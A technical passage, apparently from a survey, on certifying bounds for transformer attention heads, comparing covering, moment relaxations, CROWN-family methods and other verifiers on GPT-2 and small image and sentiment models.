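|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.619 to 0.708 | 1.1 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.210 to 0.284 | 3.1 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.075 to 0.108 | −1.9 | 0.075 |

Token 2 has the highest value and gains 0.039 before it reaches its upper limit. Of this, 0.015 comes from token 3 and the rest from token 1. The certificate is 1.442, while the original output was 1.219.

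A smaller scheduling set would give a slightly better bound. Token 2's weight reaches its upper limit only when token 1's score is at its lowest, while token 3's weight reaches its lower limit only when token 1's score is at its highest. The polytope limits each weight separately, so it allows both at once. The method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi avoids this by optimizing over the scores directly. The best choice always puts the tokens with the highest values at the top of their score intervals and the others at the bottom, so after sorting the tokens by value, only $n + 1$ combinations need to be checked. In the example, this method gives a bound of 1.411. The GPT-2 tests used the polytope, so they may slightly understate what covering can achieve.

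### A limit on the gap

Let $R$ be half the distance between the largest and the smallest value that any token can have along the specification. If $r$ is the certificate and $p^*$ the true worst case, then

$$0 \le r - p^* \le \Delta R$$

The proof starts from the input in which each token has the vector that gives it its largest value. This input is admissible, so it has a real attention pattern. The certificate uses the same values with a different pattern. Both patterns lie within a total distance of $\Delta/2$ from $\hat{a}$, so they differ by at most $\Delta$ in total. Every value lies within $R$ of the middle of the range, so the two outputs differ by at most $\Delta R$.

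The number of tokens and their dimension affect this limit only through $\Delta$ and $R$. In the example, $\Delta R = 0.2 \times 2.6 = 0.52$, but the actual gap is much smaller. If the scores and values can vary independently, the true worst case is 1.411 and the gap is 0.031. If each token's score falls by as much as its value rises, the true worst case is 1.354 and the gap is 0.088, about a third of the range over which the output can move.

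The limit becomes much stronger when one token dominates. Suppose that its lowest possible score exceeds every other token's highest possible score by a margin $\gamma$. Then the gap is at most

$$\frac{4(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\gamma}}\, R$$

With five tokens and a margin of 8, this is about 0.005 times $R$. The attention pattern in such a head can barely change, so it matters little whether a verifier freezes it or covers it. Trained heads rarely have such a margin once their inputs can vary. Ataei found a provably dominant token in only two of 6,480 test cases on GPT-2.

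### Why intervals alone leave a first-order gap

Since $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to the perturbation radius, $\Delta R$ is a first-order bound in that radius. To show that a better analysis could not improve the order, Ataei constructs a family of examples, one of which is a head with two tokens. The first token has score 0 and value −1. The second has score $t/2$ and value $-2t$, where $t$ is between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. Raising $t$ therefore raises the second token's attention weight but lowers its value.

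The true maximum is at $t = -\rho$, where the value is highest and the weight lowest, but the certificate combines the highest value with the highest weight. Its relative gap is 0.171 for $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.146 for $\rho = 0.01$, and approaches 1/7 as the radius $\rho$ goes to zero.

As with the earlier pair of two-key heads, no method that uses only score intervals and value ranges can do better. If the score and the value depended on two independent numbers instead of both depending on $t$, the intervals and ranges would stay the same, but the certificate would be exact. This limit also applies to the method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi when it uses each token's largest value.

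### Which worst cases are computable

How hard it is to compute the exact worst case depends on which tokens may vary. The table lists what is known about this difficulty for one head, according to Ataei.

| What varies | Exact worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores within intervals, values fixed | Computable by sorting |
| Tokens in boxes or ellipsoids, query fixed | Computable in polynomial time |
| Every token, including the query, chosen from a list | Computable in polynomial time |
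| Query and one other token in boxes | NP-hard |
| The same, with a score that ranges over an interval of length 1.12 to 2 | NP-hard even to approximate closely |
| Query and several other tokens in balls | Not known in general |

The fixed-query case is easy because the head's output is a ratio of two sums:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The output exceeds $\theta$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \theta)$ is positive. If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so maximizing the terms separately and adding the results gives the maximum of the sum. The true worst case is the $\theta$ at which this maximum is zero, and bisection finds it. For each token, the possible pairs $(s_j, h_j)$ of score and value form a polygon if the token varies in a box and an ellipse if it varies in an ellipsoid. Both shapes are simple enough to search exactly.

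Lists of substitutions require repeating the calculation for each option of the query word. In the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with five options per word, this takes fewer than 500 query-key scores.

The problem becomes hard when a query and a key vary together in boxes. The proof translates the maximum cut problem, which is known to be hard, into attention. In that problem, one divides the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Suppose the score of a token is $u^\top Q u'$ divided by a constant, where $u$ comes from the query, $u'$ comes from the key, and all their entries lie between −1 and 1. The largest score occurs when every entry is −1 or 1, and these entries divide the nodes into two groups. For a suitable matrix $Q$, finding this score solves the maximum cut problem. This holds even if the head's values are fixed and there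 are only two tokens.

Approximation is hard too. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score spans an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can give every such head a certificate with a relative gap of at most 1/200. This holds for any way of choosing a scheduling set and any LMI solvable in polynomial time. The result concerns worst-case heads built from graphs, so it does not imply that trained heads are this hard.

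### What the Unique Games theorem adds

One of Ataei's remarks assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns constraint problems where each constraint links two variables and the value of one determines the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems where almost all constraints can hold together from problems where almost none can. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture, and that the proof comes with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

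The remark is about the largest score that two tokens can produce when both vary in boxes centered at zero. The semidefinite relaxation mentioned earlier estimates this score to within a factor of Grothendieck's constant, $K_G$, which is known only to lie between 1.676 and 1.783. *The Grothendieck constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound* (2011) describes a theorem by Raghavendra and Steurer that any polynomial-time algorithm with a factor below $K_G$ would refute the conjecture.

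The conjecture is now a theorem, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes its proof as a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from the NP-complete problem 3SAT. It is therefore NP-hard to estimate the largest score within any fixed factor below $K_G$, so no efficient method can guarantee a better fixed factor than the semidefinite relaxation unless P = NP. The proof closed a fairly small gap, since Briët, Regev and Saket had already shown NP-hardness up to a factor of $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$ without the conjecture, according to *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025).

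These results also strengthen the limit on certificates. Ataei did not try to optimize the constant 1/200, which rests on an older hardness result for maximum cut. Repeating the argument with the factor $\pi/2$ raises the constant to about 0.21, and using $K_G$ instead raises it to about 0.24. An efficient certificate must therefore have a relative gap of more than 0.24 on some heads of this kind, unless P = NP.

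### Linking weights and values again

Ataei's second certificate is a moment relaxation. To set it up, collect the changes to all tokens and all attention weights in one vector $\xi$. For a real input, the matrix

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ \xi \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

contains every product of two entries of $\xi$. Among them are the products of query and key changes, which determine the scores, and the products of weights and token changes, which determine the output. Both the scores and the output are linear functions of the entries of $X$.

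Every such matrix is positive semidefinite and has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which is not convex. The matrices it allows contain averages over several inputs instead of values from a single input. The first row holds the average of each entry of $\xi$, and the other rows hold the average products, which statisticians call moments.

The softmax also needs a relaxation. Let $t_j$ be the score of token $j$ minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, so that $a_j = e^{t_j}$. A convex program can enforce $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ exactly. It bounds $a_j$ from above by the straight line that meets the exponential curve at both ends of the interval for $t_j$. If the interval has width $w_j$, the line lies above the curve by at most $a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} w_j^2/8$. This bound is about 0.1% of $a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}$ for a width of 0.1 and 12.5% for a width of 1.

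The program also requires $(a_j - a_j^{\mathrm{lo}})(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} - a_j)$ to be non-negative on average, which keeps the standard deviation of each weight below half the width of its interval. The covariance between a weight and the value of its token is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} - a_j^{\mathrm{lo}})\, \nu_j$$

where $\nu_j$ is the most by which the value can change. Both factors shrink in proportion to the radius, so their product shrinks with its square.

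This is why the moment relaxation is more accurate than covering. The average token changes always form an admissible input, and the average weights must stay close to the pattern that this input produces. The bound can exceed the true maximum only through the covariances and the looseness of the straight line. Ataei proves that

$$r_{\mathrm{mom}} - p^* \le K + \eta R + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j (a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} - a_j^{\mathrm{lo}})\, \nu_j$$

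Here $r_{\mathrm{mom}}$ is the new certificate, and $\eta$ bounds how much the product of a query change and a key change can alter a score. The term $K$ is the total slack left by the straight lines, weighted by how far each token's value can exceed the head's output. Tokens with low values contribute nothing to $K$, because extra attention on them can't raise the output. All three terms are second-order.

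On the two-token head with the first-order gap, the moment relaxation returns the exact worst case up to the solver's precision. It is not exact in general, because a second-order gap remains when the token moves in a disc where one direction changes its score and another changes its value.

The condition on the standard deviation is essential. Ataei tested small artificial heads and estimated what power of the radius each gap shrinks in proportion to. The power was about 2 for the moment relaxation, but only 1.10 to 1.35 when the condition was weakened. It was about 1 for covering, as the theory predicts.

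A semidefinite solver returns an approximate answer, which can be slightly too low to be a valid bound. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the solver's answer was lower than an output the head could produce. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to compute a separate bound that is valid even if the solver has not fully converged. This bound includes a generous allowance for rounding errors, but Ataei does not rigorously prove that the allowance is sufficient.

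### The test on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads on five ordinary sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. For the comparison with other methods, each head computes its output at the fifth token and so reads five tokens. Every token can move within a ball around its normalized vector. The relative radius is the ball's radius divided by the vector's length, so a value of 0.01 allows a change of up to 1%. The specification measures the output along its original direction.

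This setup differs from verifying a whole model. Each token moves independently, but in a real network changing one word alters many tokens together in later layers. The balls also contain vectors that layer normalization can't produce, since it gives all tokens the same length before it applies the gain and bias. The specification describes a single head and isn't a safety property. The sentences are also far shorter than the 1,024 tokens GPT-2 can read.

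With the query fixed, Ataei measured every gap against the exact worst case. When the query varied, no exact answer was available, so Ataei used the largest output that a local search found. If the search missed the true maximum, the real gaps are smaller than the reported ones. In all 2,880 fixed-query cases with five tokens, the same kind of search matched the exact maximum to within a billionth of the spread of the values.

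The table shows median relative gaps, with 720 cases in each row. CROWN is the standard bound propagation method, and α-CROWN is a version that adjusts its linear bounds to each problem.

| Query | Relative radius | Covering | CROWN | α-CROWN | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Varying | 0.002 | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| Varying | 0.005 | 0.233 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
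| Varying | 0.01 | 0.269 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |
| Fixed | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Fixed | 0.005 | 0.181 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 0.193 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Fixed | 0.02 | 0.215 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |

The relative gap is measured against the output's full range. For small perturbations, the original output lies near the middle of that range and can rise by only about half of it, so the error as a share of the possible increase is about twice the relative gap. At the smallest radius, covering overstates the possible increase by roughly 41%, CROWN by 17% and the moment relaxation by 2%.

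An error of about 40% is far smaller than in the earlier two-key example, where extreme cancellation made the covering range 39 times too wide. An error of this size can arise in a simple case. Suppose that one token can raise the output by 1 either by increasing its value or by attracting more attention, and that these require changes in perpendicular directions. The best combined change raises the output by $\sqrt{2}$, while covering adds the two effects and allows 2. The relative gap is $(2 - \sqrt{2})/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.21$, close to the median of 0.205. The match may be a coincidence, since real heads read several tokens with different effects. But perpendicular directions are at least plausible, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

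Covering's error is large even at tiny radii, but it grows slowly as the radius increases. CROWN's error starts smaller but grows much faster, so when the query varies, covering is already more accurate at a radius of 0.005. At 0.01, covering's median gap is about one eighth of CROWN's. Covering's bound also can't exceed the highest of the tokens' largest values, because it is a weighted average of them. Covering's advantage over CROWN depends on narrow score intervals. Ataei computed these with a semidefinite relaxation, which at these radii made them about 3.3 times narrower than a standard inequality would. Plain interval arithmetic, which propagates a separate range for every number, had median relative gaps between 5.7 and 19.

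The moment relaxation had a smaller gap than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and in 96% of them the gap was at most half as large, but it takes far more computation. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 optimization steps barely changed the comparison, so α-CROWN's larger gap does not come from stopping the optimization too early.

### When the attention pattern moves too much

The moment relaxation also becomes loose as the radius grows, because GPT-2's attention patterns are very sensitive. At a relative radius of 0.001, the upper limit on a token's attention weight is typically up to 1.3 times the lower limit. At 0.01 it is up to 14 times, so a 1% change in the normalized tokens is enough to make the scheduling set very large. If the query is fixed, the logarithm of the ratio between the upper and lower limits is less than half as large, which helps explain why all the methods do better.

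The next table shows how many heads the moment relaxation can bound with a relative gap of at most 0.1 when the query varies. At the two largest radii, the table also includes heads that read 9 and 13 tokens.

| Relative radius | Share with a relative gap of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.002 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 37% |
| 0.02 | 24% |

Longer inputs make the bounds looser. At a radius of 0.01, the median gap for heads with 5 input tokens is 0.269 for covering and 0.098 for the moment relaxation. Including heads with 9 and 13 input tokens raises these medians to 0.322 and 0.135.

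The total slack in the softmax relaxation predicts these gaps only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Weighting each token's slack by how far its value can exceed the head's lowest output raises the correlation to 0.91. Tightening the bounds on every attention weight would therefore waste much of the effort, since many of the weights belong to tokens whose values are too low to affect the maximum.

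Ataei divides a problem into smaller ones by cutting the interval of one score in half and certifying each half separately, rather than by dividing the input space. A head that reads five tokens has only five scores to cut, while the tokens have 3,840 entries. On one sentence at a radius of 0.01, solving up to 24 semidefinite programs per head reduced the median relative gap from 0.087 to 0.020. On half of these heads, choosing each cut by its predicted effect on the bound reduced the gap to 0.013, compared with 0.029 when cutting the score with the most slack. Cutting scores can't remove the error from the product of query and key changes, so when the query varies, some gap may remain no matter how many cuts are made.

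## How existing verifiers bound attention

On GPT-2's heads, CROWN was more accurate than covering for very small perturbations and much less accurate for larger ones. Both results come from how bound propagation treats a product of two uncertain numbers.

### Intervals and planes

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation. It gives every number in the network a lower and upper limit and computes the limits of each result from those of its inputs. This takes little more work than running the network, but an interval contains no information about what a number depends on. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places $x - x$ between −1 and 1.

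In a transformer these errors build up quickly. Shi and colleagues let the embedding of one word vary in a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews. Interval arithmetic certified an average radius of 0.00031, and their method, which uses linear bounds, certified 0.483. The closest real word that changed the classifier's answer was 1.005 away on average, so the true safe radius can't average more than that.

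Linear bounds for a product follow from a simple observation. If $x$ lies between $x^{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $x^{\mathrm{hi}}$, and $y$ between $y^{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $y^{\mathrm{hi}}$, then $(x - x^{\mathrm{lo}})(y^{\mathrm{hi}} - y)$ and $(x^{\mathrm{hi}} - x)(y - y^{\mathrm{lo}})$ are never negative. Multiplying them out gives two upper bounds:

$$xy \le y^{\mathrm{hi}} x + x^{\mathrm{lo}} y - x^{\mathrm{lo}} y^{\mathrm{hi}}, \qquad xy \le y^{\mathrm{lo}} x + x^{\mathrm{hi}} y - x^{\mathrm{hi}} y^{\mathrm{lo}}$$

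Each right-hand side is a plane that lies above the surface $z = xy$. Two lower planes follow in the same way.

In the earlier example $x(1-x)$, let $x$ lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so that $y = 1 - x$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The first plane is $0.8x + 0.2y - 0.16$. Substituting $1 - x$ for $y$ turns it into $0.6x + 0.04$, which is at most 0.28. The same substitution turns the second plane into $0.2x + 0.16$, which is at most 0.24, the true maximum. Either plane proves the specification $\varphi \le 0.3$, which bounding the factors separately could not.

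A plane exceeds the product by at most the width of one interval times the width of the other. Both widths shrink with the perturbation radius, so this error is second-order. Covering has a first-order error because it drops the relation between the two factors, which explains why CROWN does better at small radii. Ataei notes that nobody has established an order of accuracy for linear bound propagation through transformers. But on GPT-2 heads with a fixed query, CROWN's relative gap grew almost in proportion to the radius, as expected of a second-order method.

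### From the scores back to the input

CROWN starts from the specification and works backward. Suppose it has already found the bound $\varphi \le w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ holds the numbers in some layer. Suppose too that each $z_i$ lies between two linear functions $L_i$ and $U_i$ of the layer before. Then

$$\varphi \le \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i U_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i L_i + b$$

This bound is linear in the earlier layer, so the verifier can repeat the same step until only the input remains. If the input varies in a ball of radius $\rho$ around $x^*$, the largest value of a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ is $w \cdot x^* + b + \rho \|w\|$. Terms cancel before this last step, so the bound on $x - x$ is zero.

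For an attention head, the method of Shi and colleagues goes through these operations:

1. Queries, keys and values are linear in the tokens, so they add no error.
2. Each score is a sum of products of query and key entries, 64 of them in GPT-2 small. Every product gets a lower and an upper plane.
3. The exponential of each score lies below the chord between the ends of its interval and above any tangent.
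4. The sum of the exponentials is linear, and its reciprocal again gets a chord and a tangent.
5. Each attention weight is an exponential times that reciprocal, which requires planes again.
6. The output is a sum of weights times values, which requires planes once more.

Working backward through attention is slow because the output at each position depends on the tokens at all positions. Shi and colleagues therefore carry the bounds forward through the attention layers, as linear functions of the perturbed words alone, and work backward everywhere else. On a small Yelp model, this took 26 seconds, compared with 140 for working backward throughout, and the average certified radius was 0.946 instead of 0.947. Working forward throughout took 12 seconds, but the average certified radius was only 0.599.

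Linear bounds improve on covering for the two-key heads from earlier. For $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the weight on the first key is at most $0.507 + 0.462u$. Substituting this line into the planes for weight times value gives the following upper bounds on the output.

| Value of first key | True maximum | Covering | First plane | Second plane | Average of the planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + u$ | 1.097 | 1.097 | 1.107 | 1.100 | 1.104 |
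| $1 - u$ | 0.500 | 1.097 | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.642 |

For the value $1 - u$, neither plane alone proves that the output stays below 0.8, but their average, which is also a valid bound, does. The first plane is highest at $u = 0.5$ and the second at $u = -0.5$, so averaging them lowers the peak. For $1 + u$, the largest weight and the largest value do occur together, and covering is slightly better.

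### Which dependencies survive

The three methods lose different information at each step.

| Step | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query times key | Keeps only a range for each score | Keep the linear part of each score's dependence on the input | Needs score ranges from another method and keeps nothing else |
| Softmax | Keeps only a range for each weight | Keep a slope for each score, but in the version of Shi and colleagues not the fact that the weights sum to one | Keeps the fact that the weights sum to one, but not their dependence on the input |
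| Weight times value | Combines the largest weight with the largest value | Keep the linear part of both | Is exact for each pattern, but combines the worst pattern with the worst values |
| Next layer | Starts again from ranges | Keep the linear part | Keeps the exact linear map for each pattern, but lets the patterns of different layers vary independently |

The weakness of linear bounds is that their errors add up. Ataei shows that any method that relaxes one operation at a time incurs the sum of the largest second-order errors of all the operations, even when no single input produces them together. For example, if the query and key in an attention score can each move by $\rho$ in any direction, the dot product of the two changes is at most $\rho^2$. Bounding the 64 products separately lets every entry of both vectors change by $\rho$ at once, which allows $64\rho^2$. The excess is negligible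 at a tiny radius but soon dominates the bound as the radius grows. In Ataei's tests on whole GPT-2 blocks, CROWN's looseness followed the predicted excess and was larger by only a small factor.

### Zonotopes and curved softmax bounds

A zonotope represents uncertain numbers as a center plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. If $x = 0.3 + 0.1e$, then $1 - x = 0.7 - 0.1e$, and their product is $0.21 + 0.04e - 0.01e^2$. The last term lies between −0.01 and 0, so we can replace it with $-0.005 + 0.005e'$, where $e'$ is a new noise term. The result, $0.205 + 0.04e + 0.005e'$, is at most 0.25. Because both factors contain the same $e$, the calculation keeps most of the relation between them. It needs only one pass from input to output.

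Bonaert and colleagues built a transformer verifier on zonotopes in 2021. It used the fact that attention weights sum to one, and it computed each weight from differences of scores, as $1/(1 + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{s_l - s_j})$, which avoids the multiplication in step 5. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, judge that the verifier was considerably faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but did not verify more.

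Both verifiers separately replaced the exponential and the reciprocal with straight lines. In simulations in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023), this linear upper bound was at least ten times looser than a constant for weights that tend to be small. The paper instead derives curved bounds for the whole softmax and replaces them with a tangent plane only at the end. Its best upper bound takes the logarithm of the attention weight and then uses a chord of the exponential. Ataei's moment relaxation bounds the weight from above with the same chord.

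On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best of these bounds raised the share of certified images from 30.0% to 71.6% when each pixel could change by up to 5/256. On a sentiment transformer, the share of certified inputs rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest radius tested, so the softmax was probably not the main source of looseness there.

### Covering inside a CROWN verifier

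Vertex-Softmax, the method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, checks only $n + 1$ combinations of scores. The proof that these are enough resembles the argument for a fixed query. Let $h_j$ be fixed values and $\theta$ the largest possible output. The scores that produce this output also maximize $\sum_j (h_j - \theta)\, e^{s_j}$, and each term of this sum depends on only one score. Tokens with $h_j$ above $\theta$ must therefore have their highest possible score, and those below it their lowest. The threshold $\theta$ is not known in advance, but it can fall in only $n + 1$ places among the sorted values.

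Vertex-CROWN, the verifier built on this theorem, uses CROWN to compute the score intervals and bound the contribution of each value. It then uses the theorem to find the worst case over all attention patterns that those intervals allow. This amounts to covering a single attention layer, with bound propagation supplying the scheduling set. The next table compares Vertex-CROWN with plain CROWN on MNIST classifiers with one attention layer, showing the share of correctly classified images that each method certified. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

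| Task | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

As on the GPT-2 heads, covering helps most at larger radii, where CROWN's errors grow fastest. A certificate here requires a positive lower bound on the correct answer's lead over the other answers. On the two-digit task, with radius 0.05 and 16 tokens, the average bound was −74.5 for CROWN and −2.1 for Vertex-CROWN.

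The gains are smaller when an MLP follows the attention layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed both bounds and kept the better one. At radius 0.02, this raised the certified share of all test images from 5.6% to 14.0%. On a similar MNIST model, the combination took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Sorting and checking the thresholds took only 0.0002 seconds, and almost all the rest was spent bounding scores, values and later layers.

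α-CROWN is a stronger competitor. On one set of small attention blocks, it certified 25% of cases in 1.8 seconds each, while Vertex-CROWN certified 50% in 0.04 seconds. On a block with several heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN was ahead at radius 0.03, with 41.0% against 33.7%, but behind at 0.05, with 6.7% against 16.3%.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also measured the sources of the remaining error on examples small enough to search on a fine grid. For a single row of attention, the total gap was 0.205. Treating the scores as independent of one another caused 0.048 of this, and bounding the values separately from the scores, as covering does, caused the other 0.157.

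### Choosing better planes

Shi and colleagues' verifier always uses the same upper plane to bound a product. No other upper plane is closer to the surface on average over the rectangle of possible inputs, though some are equally close. But Huang and colleagues point out that a proof depends on the gap at the worst input, not the average gap. That input isn't known beforehand, so they leave the planes adjustable and use gradient descent to choose the ones that give the best final bound.

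They try two families of planes. One consists of weighted averages of the two planes above, which are all equally close to the product on average. The other starts from a curved upper bound. With $m_x$ and $m_y$ as the midpoints of the intervals and $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_y$ as half their widths, it is

$$U(x, y) = xy - \frac{\epsilon_y}{2\epsilon_x}(x - m_x)^2 - \frac{\epsilon_x}{2\epsilon_y}(y - m_y)^2 + \epsilon_x \epsilon_y$$

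This surface is concave, so any plane tangent to it lies above it and is also a valid bound. The surface has an average gap of $\frac{2}{3}\epsilon_x\epsilon_y$, compared with $\epsilon_x\epsilon_y$ for the best plane.

Liu and colleagues reach the first family by a different route. The lower of two planes $U_1$ and $U_2$ is a better bound than either, but it has a crease and is not linear. They write it as

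$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$$

For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the line $\alpha t$ is never above $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives $(1 - \alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$, the same weighted average. The ReLU form is useful because researchers have studied how to choose $\alpha$ for ReLU networks for years. Liu and colleagues test a simple rule that picks 0 or 1, and a version that optimizes every $\alpha$ and stops as soon as the proof succeeds.

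Both papers test sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews and on SST, a set of film reviews, and compare the certified radius with that of Shi and colleagues. Huang and colleagues found that their methods certified a larger radius in more than 85% of cases, though the increase was usually small. With weighted averages, the average radius on Yelp rose from 0.307 to 0.323 for one layer and from 0.130 to 0.142 for three. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes.

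Liu and colleagues sometimes reported much larger gains. They ran 140 tasks on each of ten models, including versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Their optimized version did about as well as the fixed planes on one-layer SST models, but certified up to 3.6 times the radius on the deepest models. Optimization did not always help. On one-layer SST models, with changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, the fixed planes did better in 22 of 50 cases and the weighted averages in 21, even though the averages include the fixed planes as a special case.

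Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization because this tightens the bounds and hardly affects accuracy. The later experiments in these comparisons use the same simplified models, at least for the standard transformers.

### Splitting into cases

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, bound each one separately, and divide again wherever the proof fails. This is branch-and-bound. For a ReLU, the natural cases are a positive and a negative input, because the function is linear in each. α,β-CROWN combines such splits with CROWN's bounds. The α stands for adjustable slopes, and the β for multipliers that make use of the condition defining a case. If that condition is $g(x) \ge 0$, then for every $\beta \ge 0$

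$$\varphi(x) \le \varphi(x) + \beta\, g(x)$$

An upper bound on the right-hand side therefore holds throughout the case, and the verifier can search for the $\beta$ that minimizes this bound.

Attention has no such natural cases. GenBaB (Shi et al., 2025) extends branch-and-bound to general nonlinear functions. It can split the interval of a value inside the network at a chosen point, so that the chords and planes on each side fit more closely. Enough splits can make the relaxation very accurate, but each one can double the number of cases.

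The LPV approach could split its scheduling set in the same way, but this would tighten the bound only if each piece also restricts the inputs. In the two-key head with value $1 - u$, for example, the range of the attention weight can be cut at 0.5. If the value may still lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the upper piece gives 0.731 × 1.5 = 1.097, the same bound as without the cut. But a weight above 0.5 requires $u \ge 0$, so the value in that piece is at most 1 and the bound falls to 0.731. The lower piece gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so one cut is enough to prove that the output stays below 0.8.

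Here the condition on the input is linear. In a real attention head, whether a score exceeds a threshold depends on a product of query and key, so the verifier must relax the condition itself.

A better bound for one operation can help more than a long branch-and-bound search. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran a branch-and-bound verifier from the CROWN family on 24 small attention problems, with a limit of 600 seconds each. It proved 12, left 10 undecided and failed with an error on 2. Vertex-CROWN, which uses such a bound, proved 15 of the same 24 in 0.03 seconds each.

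### Exact verification with sparsemax

Exact verification becomes easier if the model uses a different function to turn scores into weights. Sparsemax takes the vector of scores and finds the closest vector of non-negative weights that sum to one. The weights are

$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0)$$

with $\tau$ chosen to make the sum equal one. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the worked row, $\tau$ is 1 and the first token gets all the attention. If the second score rises to 1.5, $\tau$ becomes 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

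Sparsemax attention weights are linear in the scores once we know which tokens have non-zero weights, much as a ReLU is linear once we know the sign of its input. A solver can represent which tokens have non-zero weights with binary variables. The products of queries with keys and of weights with values are still quadratic, but some solvers handle quadratic constraints exactly. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, Liao and colleagues verified sparsemax transformers this way in 2023.

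The result does not carry over to softmax models, whose exponentials are not quadratic. Even for sparsemax, $n$ tokens have $2^n - 1$ possible sets of non-zero weights. A solver can rule out many at once, but the search may still be very long. Sparsemax also would not give an LPV proof a finite list of attention patterns, because the weights vary continuously within each set.

### Quadratic constraints

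The quadratic constraints of robust control, mentioned earlier, take the place of the nonlinear functions in a network. For a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$, the constraints in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* are

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y\,(y - x) = 0$$

and they describe the function exactly. For a smooth function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, the differences between any two inputs and their outputs satisfy $\Delta y\,(\Delta y - \Delta x) \le 0$. This is less precise, because many functions satisfy it.

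The proof then uses a technique known as the S-procedure, which adds up constraints with non-negative multipliers. It works well on the running example. For $x$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the product $(x - 0.2)(0.4 - x)$ is never negative, and

$$0.24 - x(1-x) = (x - 0.2)(0.4 - x) + 2\,(x - 0.4)^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative on this interval, so $x(1-x)$ is at most 0.24, which is the exact maximum. Here the constraint's multiplier is 1. In a network the multipliers are unknown, and requiring the remainder to be nonnegative gives an LMI. Software can search for the multipliers that give the smallest bound.

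This LMI covers all layers together, whereas the chain of matrices $P_k$ described earlier passes from one layer to the next through a single ellipsoid. The LMI can also relate neurons in different layers, because they all use the same activation function. On random ReLU networks with ten inputs and two hidden layers, the exact maximum averaged 2.04. The semidefinite program gave a bound of 2.52 in 8 seconds, while a linear program gave 7.62 almost instantly. With five hidden layers, the semidefinite program gave 219 in 165 seconds and the linear program gave 3,005. Including constraints between all pairs of neurons is impractical even for medium-sized networks, but most pairs did not tighten the bound.

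The same paper lists the softmax among the functions with slope between 0 and 1. For two sets of scores, the changes in scores and weights satisfy

$$\|\Delta a\|^2 \le \Delta a \cdot \Delta s$$

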